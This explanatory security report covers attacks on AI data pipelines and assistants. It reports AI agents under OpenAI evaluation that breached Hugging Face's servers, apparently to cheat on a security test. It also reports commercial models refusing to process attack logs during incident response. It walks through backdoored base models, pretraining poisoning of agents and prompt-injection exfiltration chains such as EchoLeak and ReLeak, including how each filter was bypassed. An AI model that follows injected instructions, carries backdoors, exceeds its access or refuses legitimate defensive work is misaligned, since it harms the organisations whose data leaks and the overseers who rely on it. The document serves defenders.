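- Loaders. A loader is the program that turns a downloaded file into training records. Some publishers supply their own loader as a script alongside the data, so anyone who uses it is running the publisher's code.
- Templates. A configuration file may contain a template, which is text with gaps for the software to fill in. Template languages such as Jinja2 can also evaluate expressions, and unless the software restricts them, an expression can run commands. Models come with templates too, usually to lay out a conversation. A blog post, infosecge's *The First Practical Malicious-Model-File RCE Is Here, and It's a Jinja2 Template*, describes a flaw of this kind in SGLang, a program for running models.
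- References to other files. HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets, allows a file to keep some of its data in a separate file at a stated path. Software that opens an HDF5 file then reads whatever is at that path.
- Saved objects. Many model files use Pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects, which stores instructions for rebuilding them. Those instructions can call other code. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, from DeepLearning.AI, describes a model that used Pickle to try to give a remote computer control of the user's machine. It may have been a security researcher's test.

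### The Hugging Face intrusion

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, intruders used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for download. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating, mainly an internal research model, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

Hugging Face runs software that automatically processes uploaded datasets. The agents first tried to make it fetch credentials from an internal address of the cloud provider. According to the security vendor Elastic, this failed because the software fetched only from approved addresses. The agents then supplied an HDF5 file that listed other files on the processing machine as the location of its data. The software opened those files and returned their contents through Hugging Face's normal public interface. The contents included the software's source code, along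 with passwords and access tokens from the machine's settings.

Once they had the source code, the agents put an expression into a template in a dataset's configuration, which ran their code on the machine. They then took control of the underlying server, collected more credentials and moved into several internal clusters. They retrieved the output of their commands through Hugging Face's own interface and through datasets they had created there to hold it.

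Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to the company's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Most of those actions failed, Fortune (2026) reported. An agent can make thousands of failed attempts in four days, so the patience a human attacker would need to find a flaw gives less protection than it used to.

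Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and its published software packages were clean. According to the later timeline, the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, apparently connected with the security test they were trying to cheat on, and the only customer records they read were technical data about search queries.

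That is a small loss for an intrusion that got so far, probably more because of what the agents were looking for than because of any security control. Someone who wanted patient records could have used the same stolen credentials to search for them.

The 16 July disclosure described both flaws as ways to run code, the first being a loader that accepted remote scripts. The timeline corrected the account of the first flaw, which only read files. This matters to defenders because disabling remote scripts does not protect against a format that reads local files by design. The HDF Group's *When an HDF5 file points outside itself* explains that HDF5 behaved as documented and ran no attacker's code. HDF5's maintainers later objected, in *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability*, to people calling it an HDF5 flaw. They are right about where the fault lay, but a team that has never read the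 format's specification is in much the same position as Hugging Face was.

During the investigation, Hugging Face tried to sort through the logs with commercial language models, but they would not process real attack commands. It instead ran an open model on its own hardware, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

### Base models that repeat the next owner's data

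In *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), Feng and Tramèr tampered with BERT, an older language model, so that they could extract the private data later used to fine-tune it for text classification. According to *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), that attack required feeding arbitrary numbers into the model's first layer and observing the raw values that came out. Ordinary chat services don't allow this, but the later attack by Zhang and colleagues needs only a chat window.

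The attack relies on fine-tuning the model on users' questions as well as the answers, which is a common default in fine-tuning software. An outsider usually can't extract the memorised questions, because a chat service has the model write only the assistant's side of a conversation. The publisher gets around this by preparing the base model in advance so that it can reproduce those questions in its replies.

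Before releasing the model, the publisher trains it on an ordinary dataset with some extra examples added. In some of these, a special request names an opening word, and the reply is an exact copy of a question from the dataset that begins with that word. In others, no question begins with the named word, and the reply is that there is none, which makes the model less likely to invent questions later. The model learns a general habit of reproducing its training questions on request. When a hospital then fine-tunes the model on patients' messages, the model keeps this habit, and the same request makes it reproduce the messages.

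Zhang and colleagues checked this explanation by comparing the words the model tended to write after "Please" on request with those it had learned that users write. The distance between them was 0.61 without the preparation and 0.11 with it, on a scale where zero means identical.

The experiments used four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples that the attacker had not seen. In the realistic version, the attacker used public datasets to guess likely opening words and asked for 2,000 replies to each, which recovered up to 76.3% of the private questions word for word. An attacker who knew every opening word, and how many questions began with it, could recover 94.9% from the largest model.

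A buyer would have trouble noticing the preparation. One 7-billion-weight model scored 71.3% on a standard test of general knowledge both with and without it. Asking the finished model for its training questions did expose the simplest version of the attack. A reworded request recovered 26.7% of the questions from a prepared model and 4.6% from a clean one. But when the publisher had used a meaningless phrase as the trigger, the plain request recovered only 6.2%, close to the clean result, while the trigger recovered 35.9%.

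### Why another team recovered far less

Furukawa and Oprea ran the same attack to compare it with their own poisoning method, and it recovered between 0.22% and 5.74% of the questions. At the published rates, the attack would recover between 11 and about 3,800 of the hospital's 5,000 threads, though the two tests differed in several ways.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Furukawa and Oprea |
|---|---|---|
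| Questions recovered | Up to 76.3% | 0.22% to 5.74% |
| What counted as recovered | Exact copies | Close matches as well |
| Passes through the private data | 5 | 3 |
| Replies requested | 2,000 for each opening word | About 100 for each topic or opening word |
| Starting model | Pretrained only | Already trained to follow instructions |
| Largest model | 32 billion weights | 14 billion weights |

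The number of replies matters, but it doesn't seem to explain the difference. Furukawa and Oprea's attack went from 6.48% to 19.31% when they requested ten times as many replies. But Zhang and colleagues recovered 39.6% of the questions from a 7-billion-weight model with only 15,000 replies in total. Furukawa and Oprea recovered 1.04% from a version of the same model with about 20,000 replies, in a test on a dataset of financial questions that Zhang and colleagues had also used.

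Question length can't explain the whole gap either. Longer questions are harder to copy accurately, and the mathematics and programming questions in Furukawa and Oprea's main tests averaged 64 and 170 tokens. But the rates were also low for the financial questions, which averaged 12 tokens.

That leaves the starting model and the number of training passes as the likelier causes. Zhang and colleagues found that leakage rises with each pass and levels off after seven or eight. A model that has already had extensive instruction training may also be harder to train in the new behavior, though nobody seems to have tested this separately. In half of Furukawa and Oprea's twelve combinations of model and dataset, the prepared model leaked less than a clean one, which suggests that it often hadn't learned the behavior at all. Furukawa and Oprea also had less reason than a real attacker to adjust the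 attack until it worked.

A hospital that fine-tunes an instruction-trained model for three passes is closer to Furukawa and Oprea's set-up, so the lower figures probably better predict how well the attack would work if used as published. A publisher who wants the data and is willing to experiment first might do better than those figures suggest.

Leaving the questions out of what the model learns to predict is an easy defence with good evidence behind it. When Zhang and colleagues did this, the attack practically stopped working, and the average share of a question that the model reproduced correctly before its first error fell from 29.8% to 5.2%. Furukawa and Oprea's tests of their poisoning attack also supported this defence. Differential privacy stopped the leak too, but it cut the model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 14.0% to 4.6% at best. The model was already poor at mathematics,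 so this result is weak evidence of how much differential privacy would reduce accuracy elsewhere.

The publisher also has to be able to query the finished model. If only hospital staff can use the assistant, the publisher needs help from someone inside. If the hospital offers the same model to patients, hiding the model's origin gives little protection, because the publisher can add a second trigger that makes a prepared model identify itself. Zhang and colleagues added such a trigger, and it worked in 81% to 99% of replies on the two models they tried.

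### Backdoors that the publisher did not plant

An honest publisher can also pass on a backdoor, because base models learn from web pages that anyone can write. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) tests whether such a backdoor can survive all the later training that turns a base model into an agent.

Hu and colleagues trained models with up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. Many of the poisoned documents looked like routine technical writing, such as a note about a software update, and stated as fact that a certain kind of file path calls for a certain command. The command downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it, so the attacker can change what it does at any time. The researchers then trained the models on clean data to follow instructions and use a command line.

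When a user's request contained a path of the right kind, the largest agent ran the command in at least one of 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts. Counting success over 32 tries makes the attack look somewhat more effective, since the figure implies only that a single try succeeds at least 8% of the time, though the true rate could be much higher. Still, a busy agent may well encounter such a path 32 times in a week.

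The trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, which the victim's own staff would type during their work. The success rate was only 10.5% when the trigger was instead a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. Without any trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in no more than 0.06% of samples and did about as well as clean models on tests of ability. The backdoor's success rate also rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% in larger ones. It is not known whether this trend continues up to the size of the leading commercial models.

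This backdoor lets the attacker get whatever the agent's account can access, rather than making the model recite its training data. On the hospital's server, that could include all 200,000 patient records.

Poisoning 0.1% of the training data takes about 100 million tokens, or roughly 400 MB of text, which the attacker would have to spread over something like half a million documents. That would mean publishing on the web at scale, which is very different from slipping one bad file into a dataset. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, and the agent then ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. They tested this only once, and only with the rare characters as the trigger, so nobody knows how few documents the more dangerous trigger would need. Souly and colleagues needed just 250 documents, but for a much simpler behaviour.

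### An acceptance procedure for outside files

Four steps deal with most malicious files. They do much less about a prepared base model.

1. Pin the version. Record exactly which version of the dataset or model arrived, along with its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, and load only that version afterwards. This prevents the publisher, or someone who has taken over the publisher's account, from swapping in a different file after the checks. It applies equally to datasets and models, but a file that was bad on arrival stays bad. A hash doesn't show who vouched for the file either, which is the job of a signed manifest.

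2. Insist on safe formats. Plain text formats such as CSV are enough for most training records. For weights, Safetensors stores the numbers without Pickle's instructions, so it stops code hidden in a weights file. It isn't perfect: *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that the security company HiddenLayer found a way to compromise it, starting from a malicious model in another format. Any conversion from an older format is therefore best done in the isolated worker described below. If a dataset comes only as HDF5, Heber (2026), who directs The HDF Group, advises rejecting references to outside storage unless the work requires them, and being equally careful with links and plug-ins.

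3. Refuse remote code. Loading software usually has a setting that decides whether a dataset or model may run its own scripts, and it should be off. This stops scripts that the publisher supplies openly. It can't be the only protection, because the setting has failed. CSO Online's *Hugging Face Transformers RCE flaw enables stealthy compromise via AI model configs* (2026) reported in June that a model's configuration file could run code in Transformers, a widely used library, even with the setting off. In September, Kemerer (2026) warned of another Hugging Face function for which no fix was yet available, and advised developers to check the setting before their software fetches or writes anything. Keeping the library up to date helps with the first kind of flaw but not the second.

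4. Open the file in an isolated worker. This is a machine or container with no credentials, no patient records and no network connection, whose only job is to turn the outside file into plain records. It is the most valuable of the four steps against malicious files, because it limits the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet. The worker needs the file delivered to it, and somebody has to collect and check the result, which is a nuisance but not an expensive one.

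At Hugging Face, cutting off the network would not have been enough, because the HDF5 file exposed the machine's passwords through the processing software's normal output, without an outgoing connection. If the machine had held no passwords, the file could have exposed little of value. The template would still have run the agents' code, but on a machine that gave no access to other systems. Elastic also recommends an alert whenever such a worker starts a command shell or a download tool. This should cause few false alarms on a worker that only converts files.

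A base model prepared by an attacker can pass all four steps. Its weights are in a safe format, it needs no script, and it does nothing suspicious while the worker unpacks it. For the hospital, the best protection against Zhang and colleagues' attack is to train the model to predict only the staff's replies and to keep outsiders from querying it. The hospital should still remove anything the model doesn't need from those replies before training. These measures would not help against the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents, which doesn't require the hospital's data to be in the weights. Stopping that backdoor depends on limiting which commands the agent may run and what its account can reach.

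## Tracing how one crafted prompt or document gets an assistant to send data out

An attacker can steal the hospital's patient records without touching its training data or base model, and may need only to send an email. The attack has four stages, and data leaks only if all of them succeed. The attacker's text gets into something the assistant can read, the software retrieves it into the context window, the model follows the instructions in it, and the data leaves the system.

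### Why a model obeys text it was only meant to read

A model receives a stranger's email in the same sequence of tokens as its operator's instructions. Developers add markers to show where each part begins, but the markers are tokens too, so the model can still treat the email as an instruction.

Database software largely solved its version of this problem by letting programs send the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that this doesn't carry over to prompts because both the instructions and the data are free-form language, which software can't check against a fixed structure.

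A rule against following any instructions in documents would also make the assistant much less useful. Suppose a nurse asks it to deal with a referral letter in which the sender asks for the patient's latest blood results. The nurse wants the assistant to send them. To refuse only malicious requests, the assistant has to judge what the nurse would approve, and a careful attacker can write a letter that looks routine.

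### Whose prompt it is, and how long it lasts

Sometimes a user can get restricted data just by asking for it. If the hospital's assistant searches all 200,000 records with its own account, a receptionist can ask about a neighbour and read the answer on the screen. This takes no hidden text or clever wording, and the data leaves in the reply itself. Some operators try to prevent this by telling the model in the system prompt to withhold certain records, but a persistent user may get the model to ignore that instruction. It is much safer for the software to check the receptionist's own access rights before it fetches anything.

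An indirect injection comes from someone without an account. Their text enters the context window while an authorised employee is using the assistant, and the model then searches with that employee's access. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls this an "LLM scope violation" because text from outside the organisation directs the model to data inside it. Checking the employee's access rights limits the damage but doesn't prevent the leak, since the employee is allowed to see everything the assistant fetches.

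An injection that the model saves to memory also outlasts the conversation it arrived in, and deleting the original email doesn't help by then.

### How a planted document comes to be retrieved

Early injection experiments often skipped the retrieval stage. Researchers put the malicious text in the latest email and had the user ask about it, or they searched a collection that contained nothing else of interest. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (January 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues tested what happens when a planted document has to compete with genuine ones, using 11 standard search collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents. When they planted malicious instructions without adapting them to the search, the software never retrieved them for an ordinary question.

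The reason lies in how search by meaning works. An embedding model E turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, and the software compares the question q with each document D by the angle between their vectors:

sim(q, D) = E(q) · E(D) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(D)‖)

The score lies between −1 and 1, and the software returns the documents with the highest scores (five in these experiments). An instruction to steal credentials has little in common with a question about travel expenses, so it scores low and the software returns five genuine documents on travel expenses instead.

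Chang and colleagues split the planted document into the instructions and a short prefix that serves only to raise the document's score for a chosen question. The attack succeeds at this stage if the whole document scores higher than the fifth-best genuine one. Finding a prefix that is certain to do this is computationally intractable, but an automatic search for a good one costs as little as $0.21 per question with OpenAI's embedding models. A prefix of as few as ten tokens was enough. Across the 11 collections and eight embedding models, the software retrieved the planted document almost every time.

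Chang and colleagues also ran the full attack on a system of several cooperating agents built on GPT-4o. A user asked for a summary of emails on a common business topic, and the mailbox already held many genuine messages about it. One planted email made the system run a program that sent out SSH keys, the credentials for logging in to servers. The success rate is given as "over 80%" in the abstract but "up to 80%" in the introduction, and the second phrase suggests that some versions of the test did worse.

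The attacker had to guess the question in advance and get scores from the same embedding model as the victim's system, but did not need to see the mailbox or the inner workings of either model. Anyone can pay to use a commercial embedding model, so getting these scores is easy when the supplier's documentation names the model. Microsoft does not publish which embedding model Copilot uses. Ravia had considered altering the text to shift its vectors, but without knowing the embedding model, the team used a simpler method, a long email with sections on many common office subjects.

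For the hospital's patient records, an attacker may not need any of this. A nurse who asks about a patient will normally get that patient's record, including whatever the patient typed on the intake form. An attacker who registers as a patient and books an appointment can be fairly sure that staff will ask about them that day. The retrieval barrier protects a large shared collection that people search by subject, but it does little for a file that staff look up by name.

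### EchoLeak, one safeguard at a time

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a chain of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that searches a company's mail, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs, now part of the security company Cato Networks, built a working attack in January 2025. Microsoft fixed the flaws on its own servers in May, and it and Aim Labs made them public on 11 June. Ravia, who heads the Aim Labs team, describes what the attack had to get past.

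1. The injection filter. Microsoft ran a classifier meant to stop malicious instructions before they reached the model. The researchers wrote the email as if its instructions were for the employee who received it and never mentioned an assistant, and the classifier let it through. Ravia notes that good training examples for such classifiers are scarce, because an injection can take almost any subject, tone or language.

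2. Retrieval. Copilot searched outside mail together with internal documents. No safeguard kept a stranger's email out of an answer about company business, and the email's many sections made it a likely match for a range of questions.

3. The model. The email asked for the most sensitive information in the context window and for that information to go into a web address. The model, which Ravia identifies as GPT-4, did as asked.

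4. Link removal. Copilot deleted outside links from its answers before the user saw them. It recognised the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, a simple formatting language, but missed a variant that puts the address on a separate line. At this point the attack would have worked if the employee clicked.

5. Image removal. The same variant also worked for images, which removed the need for a click.

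6. The list of approved sites. A web page can give the browser a content security policy, which lists the sites it may load images from. Microsoft's policy had nearly thirty entries, mostly its own services, and the attacker's server wasn't among them. But a Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch any address that somebody passed to it. The browser sent its request to Teams, and Teams passed the data on to the attacker.

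7. The citation. Copilot would normally name the documents behind an answer, which might have led the employee to the strange email. The email asked the reader not to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out. Reddy and Gujral observe that the employee would have seen nothing worse than a broken image.

Most of these safeguards looked for signs of known attacks, such as a typical phrase or link, or an unfamiliar site. Each was sensible, and combining them made an attack take more work. But anyone can buy the product, send mail to their own account and privately try variations until one gets past every safeguard, so the layers protect less than their number suggests.

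The attack could reach anything in Copilot's context window, including the chat history and whatever Copilot fetched from the employee's mail, files and Teams messages. According to Ravia, no administrator setting would have prevented it, so customers who used Copilot normally were exposed for months and depended entirely on Microsoft for protection. Customers who could have gone without Copilot may have been able to avoid the risk.

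### When the instruction arrives in a link

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June, describes an attack on the same product that required the attacker only to send a link, instead of an email or document containing instructions. The address of Copilot's search page can contain a question, and Copilot treated any text in that part of the address as an instruction from the user. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so filters that look for suspicious sites would not flag it.

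This removed the retrieval stage and made the obedience stage much easier. The model received the text as its own user's request, so training it to distrust documents would presumably have made no difference. The remaining safeguards failed for reasons that had little to do with AI. Copilot turned any web code in its answers into plain text to make it harmless, but only after it had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then. The request went to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, whose image search fetched the attacker's address with the stolen text in it.

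Bing had been on the list of approved sites that Ravia published a year earlier. Closing the route through Teams therefore still left Bing, which could be used to send data out in much the same way.

In the demonstration, SearchLeak stole the title of an email, which can contain a login code. Varonis says the attack could also have reached message text, calendars, and files in SharePoint and OneDrive, because Copilot had all the victim's permissions. Microsoft has patched the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, and rated it critical. But The Next Web reported that it scores only 6.5 on CVSS, the standard ten-point severity scale, because the victim has to click once. A security team that ranks flaws by score alone would therefore give it only medium priority.

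Varonis' *CoSnitch* (18 August 2026) covers a similar flaw in Copilot Personal, the consumer version. A link could normally fill in a question, but the user had to press Enter to run it. The researchers found an undocumented setting that ran the question immediately. They found it by asking Copilot a follow-up question each time it explained why a prompt could not run by itself, until Copilot named the setting in one of its explanations. An assistant with information about its own software may reveal it to an attacker in the same way.

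The data also left by a different route. Copilot Personal can fetch a web page to summarise it, and the injected prompt made it fetch an address that contained the stolen data. The prompt ran to the end even if the victim closed the page immediately. In tests, it retrieved the full text of messages from a connected Gmail account, including one that contained a password. The prompt could also make Copilot encode the data first, which helps the data get past filters that look for passwords or card numbers in outgoing traffic.

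This flaw would have affected an employee who had connected a personal Copilot account to a mailbox containing patient messages, but not the hospital's managed assistant. Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft in December 2025, and the fix took about eight months.

Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes the same pattern in Atlassian's assistant Rovo, where one click on a link also ran the attacker's instructions. Like Microsoft's software, Rovo evidently treated the text in a link as the user's own words.

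### When the instruction stays in memory

The CoSnitch disclosure describes a second attack. When a user asked Copilot Personal to summarise a web page, hidden text on the page could make the model save an instruction to its permanent memory. The user received a normal summary. The instruction was then present in every conversation until somebody found and deleted it in the memory settings.

Varonis points out that the usual responses to a break-in, like changing the password, ending all sessions or setting the device up again, don't remove such an instruction. Ordinary security tools also don't show that a memory was saved, so the settings page may hold the only trace.

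In Varonis's examples, the saved text changed Copilot's answers, for instance by making it call a known software flaw harmless. Varonis says the text could also make Copilot forward its output to an attacker. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a security researcher's account of a conference talk, does describe combining memory with data exfiltration in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft has patched those flaws, which are tracked as CVE-2026-24299.

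EchoLeak could take only what was in the context window when the employee asked a question. An instruction saved in the assistant's memory could also leak data when the employee asks questions a month later, including records that did not exist when the attacker wrote it. The instruction still needs a way to send data out at that time, so blocking those routes also limits the harm from saved instructions that no one has discovered.

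### A setting that left the exit open

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports an attack on Rovo that involved no link. Rovo works across Jira, where teams track tasks, and Confluence, where they keep documents. In the demonstration, a user found a guide online, uploaded it to Rovo and asked for help organising some Jira tickets. Hidden text in the guide made Rovo collect tickets and documents, then open an address on the attacker's site with their contents attached. Rovo did not ask for approval, and a user who reopened the chat later saw only sensible suggestions about the tickets.

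The attack worked even when the organisation had switched off web search. That setting stopped Rovo from searching but left it with the tool that opens search results, and this tool would open any address the model wrote. An administrator who had changed the setting would reasonably have believed that Rovo could no longer contact outside sites. The hospital should therefore test whether the assistant can reach an outside server rather than rely on the name of a setting.

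Rovo also displayed images in its answers, which would have given an attacker another way to send data out. PromptArmor told Atlassian about the flaws on 23 May and published in August 2026, after more than two months without a substantive answer. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published. The account therefore lacks the confirmation that a vendor's fix gives the Microsoft cases, but the mechanism is simple enough for other researchers to check.

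### ReLeak and the exits that came with new features

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot from the team behind EchoLeak. All three began like EchoLeak, with an email that the employee never had to open and an ordinary question that caused Copilot to fetch it. Microsoft's injection protections blocked none of them, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). The attacks differed in how they sent the data out.

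- Images. Copilot put the data into an image address, the browser loaded it, and Bing passed the data to an outside server. SearchLeak had used a similar route, which Microsoft had patched by mid-June. The Cato team reported its flaws no earlier than 29 July, so the SearchLeak patch evidently did not stop Bing from relaying data. ReLeak also managed it without a click.

- Generated files. Copilot can now create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The attack made it save a file containing a link with the data in it, and Microsoft's own background processing then followed the link. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a Russian-language report, says that the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file.

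- Code. Copilot can write and run small programs in an isolated environment. Microsoft's documentation guarantees that no network traffic enters or leaves it. The researchers broke that isolation and sent the data straight to an outside server.

Two of these exits depend on features that let Copilot do more than answer questions. A hospital that listed every exit in 2025 could have had an outdated list a year later without changing anything itself.

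Microsoft stopped data from leaving through code on 17 September, through files on 11 November and through images on 15 November. Customers didn't have to install anything. Agents that customers build with Microsoft's tools can use the same code feature, but Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed whether the flaw affected those agents.

### The cases side by side

The fourth column shows how the researchers got data out, and the fifth shows what data the attack could have reached, which is usually more than they took.

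| Case | Way in | What the user had to do | Exit | Data within reach | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | Email | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Image, relayed by Teams | Chat history, and mail, files and messages that Copilot fetched | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) | Link to Copilot's search page | Click once | Image, relayed by Bing | Mail, calendar and files open to the user | Patched by 15 June 2026 |
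| CoSnitch, theft | Link to Copilot Personal | Click once | Copilot's page-fetching feature | Connected mail, files and calendar; chats; memory | 18 August 2026 |
| CoSnitch, memory | Web page | Ask for a summary | None needed to save the instruction | Later conversations | 18 August 2026 |
| Atlassian Rovo | Uploaded file, among others | Upload it and ask a question | Tool for opening web addresses | Jira, Confluence and connected services | None at publication |
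| ReLeak (CVE-2026-124115) | Email | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Image, relayed by Bing | Whatever the user may open | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak (CVE-2026-124132) | Email | The same | Link in a generated file | The same | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak (CVE-2026-78501) | Email | The same | Program with network access | The same | 17 September 2026 |

Researchers call several of these attacks "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to click a link or approve anything. Somebody still has to use the assistant, so an email to an employee who never opens Copilot would have no effect.

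### Which computer sends the data

The exits in these cases fall into groups according to which machine makes the outgoing request, and this decides whether the hospital could notice.

With a link or an image, the employee's browser sends the request from the hospital's own network. The hospital's firewall could record or block a request sent directly to an unknown site, but in EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the first ReLeak attack, the request went to Teams or Bing. Hospitals that use Microsoft's products can hardly block those services, and the traffic looks normal.

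When the assistant fetches a page, the request normally comes from the supplier's servers. Data left this way in CoSnitch and in PromptArmor's attack on Rovo. The hospital's network carries only the conversation between the employee and the assistant, so the firewall has no outgoing request to inspect. Varonis adds that even when someone can see the traffic, such a request looks the same as the assistant's other page requests.

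With a generated file, the data also leaves after the conversation is over, so anyone watching the employee's session would have seen it end normally. Code that runs in the supplier's cloud has the same location problem, and it can package and send data in more ways than an image request can.

An assistant can also leak data through outgoing mail, chat messages and posts in places that outsiders can read. These attacks used none of those channels. The Microsoft 365 Copilot that Reddy and Gujral describe could not send email on its own, so the researchers needed images. The hospital's assistant can send mail, so an attacker who got it to follow instructions would not need the tricks with Markdown or Teams. The permission to send mail deserves more attention than image loading, even though image loading has produced more of the published flaws.

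### How often injections succeed

Chang and colleagues measured their success rate of about 80% on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Developers have since worked on making models resist injected instructions, so the figure is probably too high for the leading models of late 2026 and isn't suitable for a risk assessment of a system that uses one. ReLeak is much more recent and shows that injection still worked on a widely used product in the summer of 2026, but it doesn't give a success rate or the number of attempts that failed first.

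A good place to look for a newer rate is a developer's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. The rate depends on how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacker could adapt, and whether the test covered the bare model or a complete product with its filters switched on. A model may resist a fixed collection of old injections very well, partly because its developer trained it on similar ones, and still fail against an attacker who studies each refusal and rewrites the text.

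The number of attempts matters because small rates add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

The table's figures are calculated, not measured, and they assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not. A filter that catches an email once will probably catch an identical copy, so resending the same email works less often than the table suggests, while an attacker who learns from each failure succeeds more often.

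Falling success rates for prompt injection suggest that training works. If a new model resists nine out of ten injections that worked on its predecessor, most crude attempts will fail, successful ones will take more skill, and each failure will give the defender a chance to notice the attack. This is a good reason to prefer the more resistant of two models.

Any attack success rate above zero is a failure when the attacker can try again. Engineers don't accept a database that runs a stranger's commands one time in a hundred, and an email costs almost nothing to send. An attacker with a copy of the product can also test attempts on it privately until one works. The Cato team did something like this for ReLeak. Antipov reports that they directed AI agents that wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. After this preparation, the victim might receive only the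 email that works.

For regulated data, the second argument seems stronger. A low rate makes random attacks unprofitable, but a hospital also has to consider an attacker who wants its records specifically and has a few weeks to work on getting them. The hospital can reasonably use published rates to choose between models, but it would be unwise to leave a way for data to get out just because the rate is low. The first argument carries somewhat more weight when the attacker cannot rehearse, for instance because the hospital built its own assistant and outsiders can neither buy a copy nor see its answers.

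### Demonstrations and crimes

The cases in the table are all researchers' demonstrations. None of the disclosures reports a theft from a real organisation, and for three of the four Microsoft cases a source says explicitly that there were no known victims. Ravia wrote that Microsoft had confirmed EchoLeak affected no customers. Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had exploited CoSnitch. According to Antipov, Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks when it published ReLeak on 3 December.

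Press reports sometimes present researchers' demonstrations as real attacks. The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), which begins *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, describes a "new ReLeak campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". No such campaign is known. Cato's researchers built the attacks and had reported all of them to Microsoft by 20 August. In an academic paper, Chang and colleagues similarly cite EchoLeak as a real-world incident in which a poisoned email took sensitive data. EchoLeak did involve a real product, but nobody has identified a victim.

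Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak counts for more than a researcher's remark that no victims are known, because the stolen data would have passed through Microsoft's Teams servers and the company could at least have searched its records. Customers would have had little evidence to find. But Microsoft also has an obvious interest in there being no victims. The companies that published these attacks have an interest too, since they sell protection against them and benefit when the danger sounds large, but Microsoft's patches confirm that the flaws in its products were real.

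Criminals may have had little need for injection while stolen passwords and ordinary phishing still work. But OWASP's incident data might also miss some thefts, since most of these attacks left the victim with a normal-looking answer or a broken image. A hospital that finds no sign of injection in its logs can't be sure none happened, particularly if it doesn't record which documents the assistant fetched before each answer.

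## Estimating how fast and how much data could leave

A warning that data can leave an AI system "in seconds" could refer to any of three times:

- The wait, from planting the malicious text or file until something triggers it.
- The transfer, from the trigger until the data is outside.
- The detection delay, from the transfer until someone notices.

Suppose a stranger emails the hospital on a Monday in October, a nurse's question triggers the email on Thursday, and the hospital learns of the leak in January. The wait was three days, the transfer took perhaps ten seconds, and detection took about three more months. Vendors tend to quote the transfer time, but the hospital has far more opportunity to act during the wait.

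### How long an attack stays dormant

Poisoned training records have no effect until someone trains a model on them and releases it. If the hospital retrains twice a year, an attacker could wait up to six months. The attacker can't speed this up and can tell that the new model is in use only from its replies.

A planted document has no effect until a question retrieves it, which may happen quickly. PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Superhuman AI, an email assistant, in which the user asked for a summary of the last hour's mail and an unopened message from that hour contained the injection. A document that matches only a rare question might never be retrieved.

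An agent that handles incoming mail by itself can act on an attacker's request almost immediately. In a demonstration published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the attacker emailed such an agent, asked for rows from a customer-support file, and waited "a few seconds" for it to act. The attacker already knew the file's name, which a real outsider might have to guess.

A malicious dataset file takes effect when software opens it, which an automated system may do within moments of the upload. The theft can still be slow, as with the Hugging Face intruders, who were active from 9 to 13 July.

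The waits below are estimates for an organisation like the hospital.

| Route | What ends the wait | Likely wait | Transfer | Why staff may not notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training records | A training run and a release | Weeks or months | One reply at a time | The queries look like ordinary use |
| Planted email or document | A question that retrieves it | Minutes to months, or forever | As the answer appears, or minutes later | The answer looks normal |
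| Email to an unattended agent | Its arrival | Almost none | Seconds | No one is watching |
| Malicious link | A click | Minutes to days | As the answer appears | The link leads to a genuine site |
| Malicious dataset file | Software opening the file | Moments to weeks | Depends on the exit | The data can leave in normal output |

### Records lost per answer

When data leaves through an assistant's answers, the narrowest point on the path sets the loss:

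records lost per answer = the smallest of (records retrieved, records the answer can hold, records the exit can carry)

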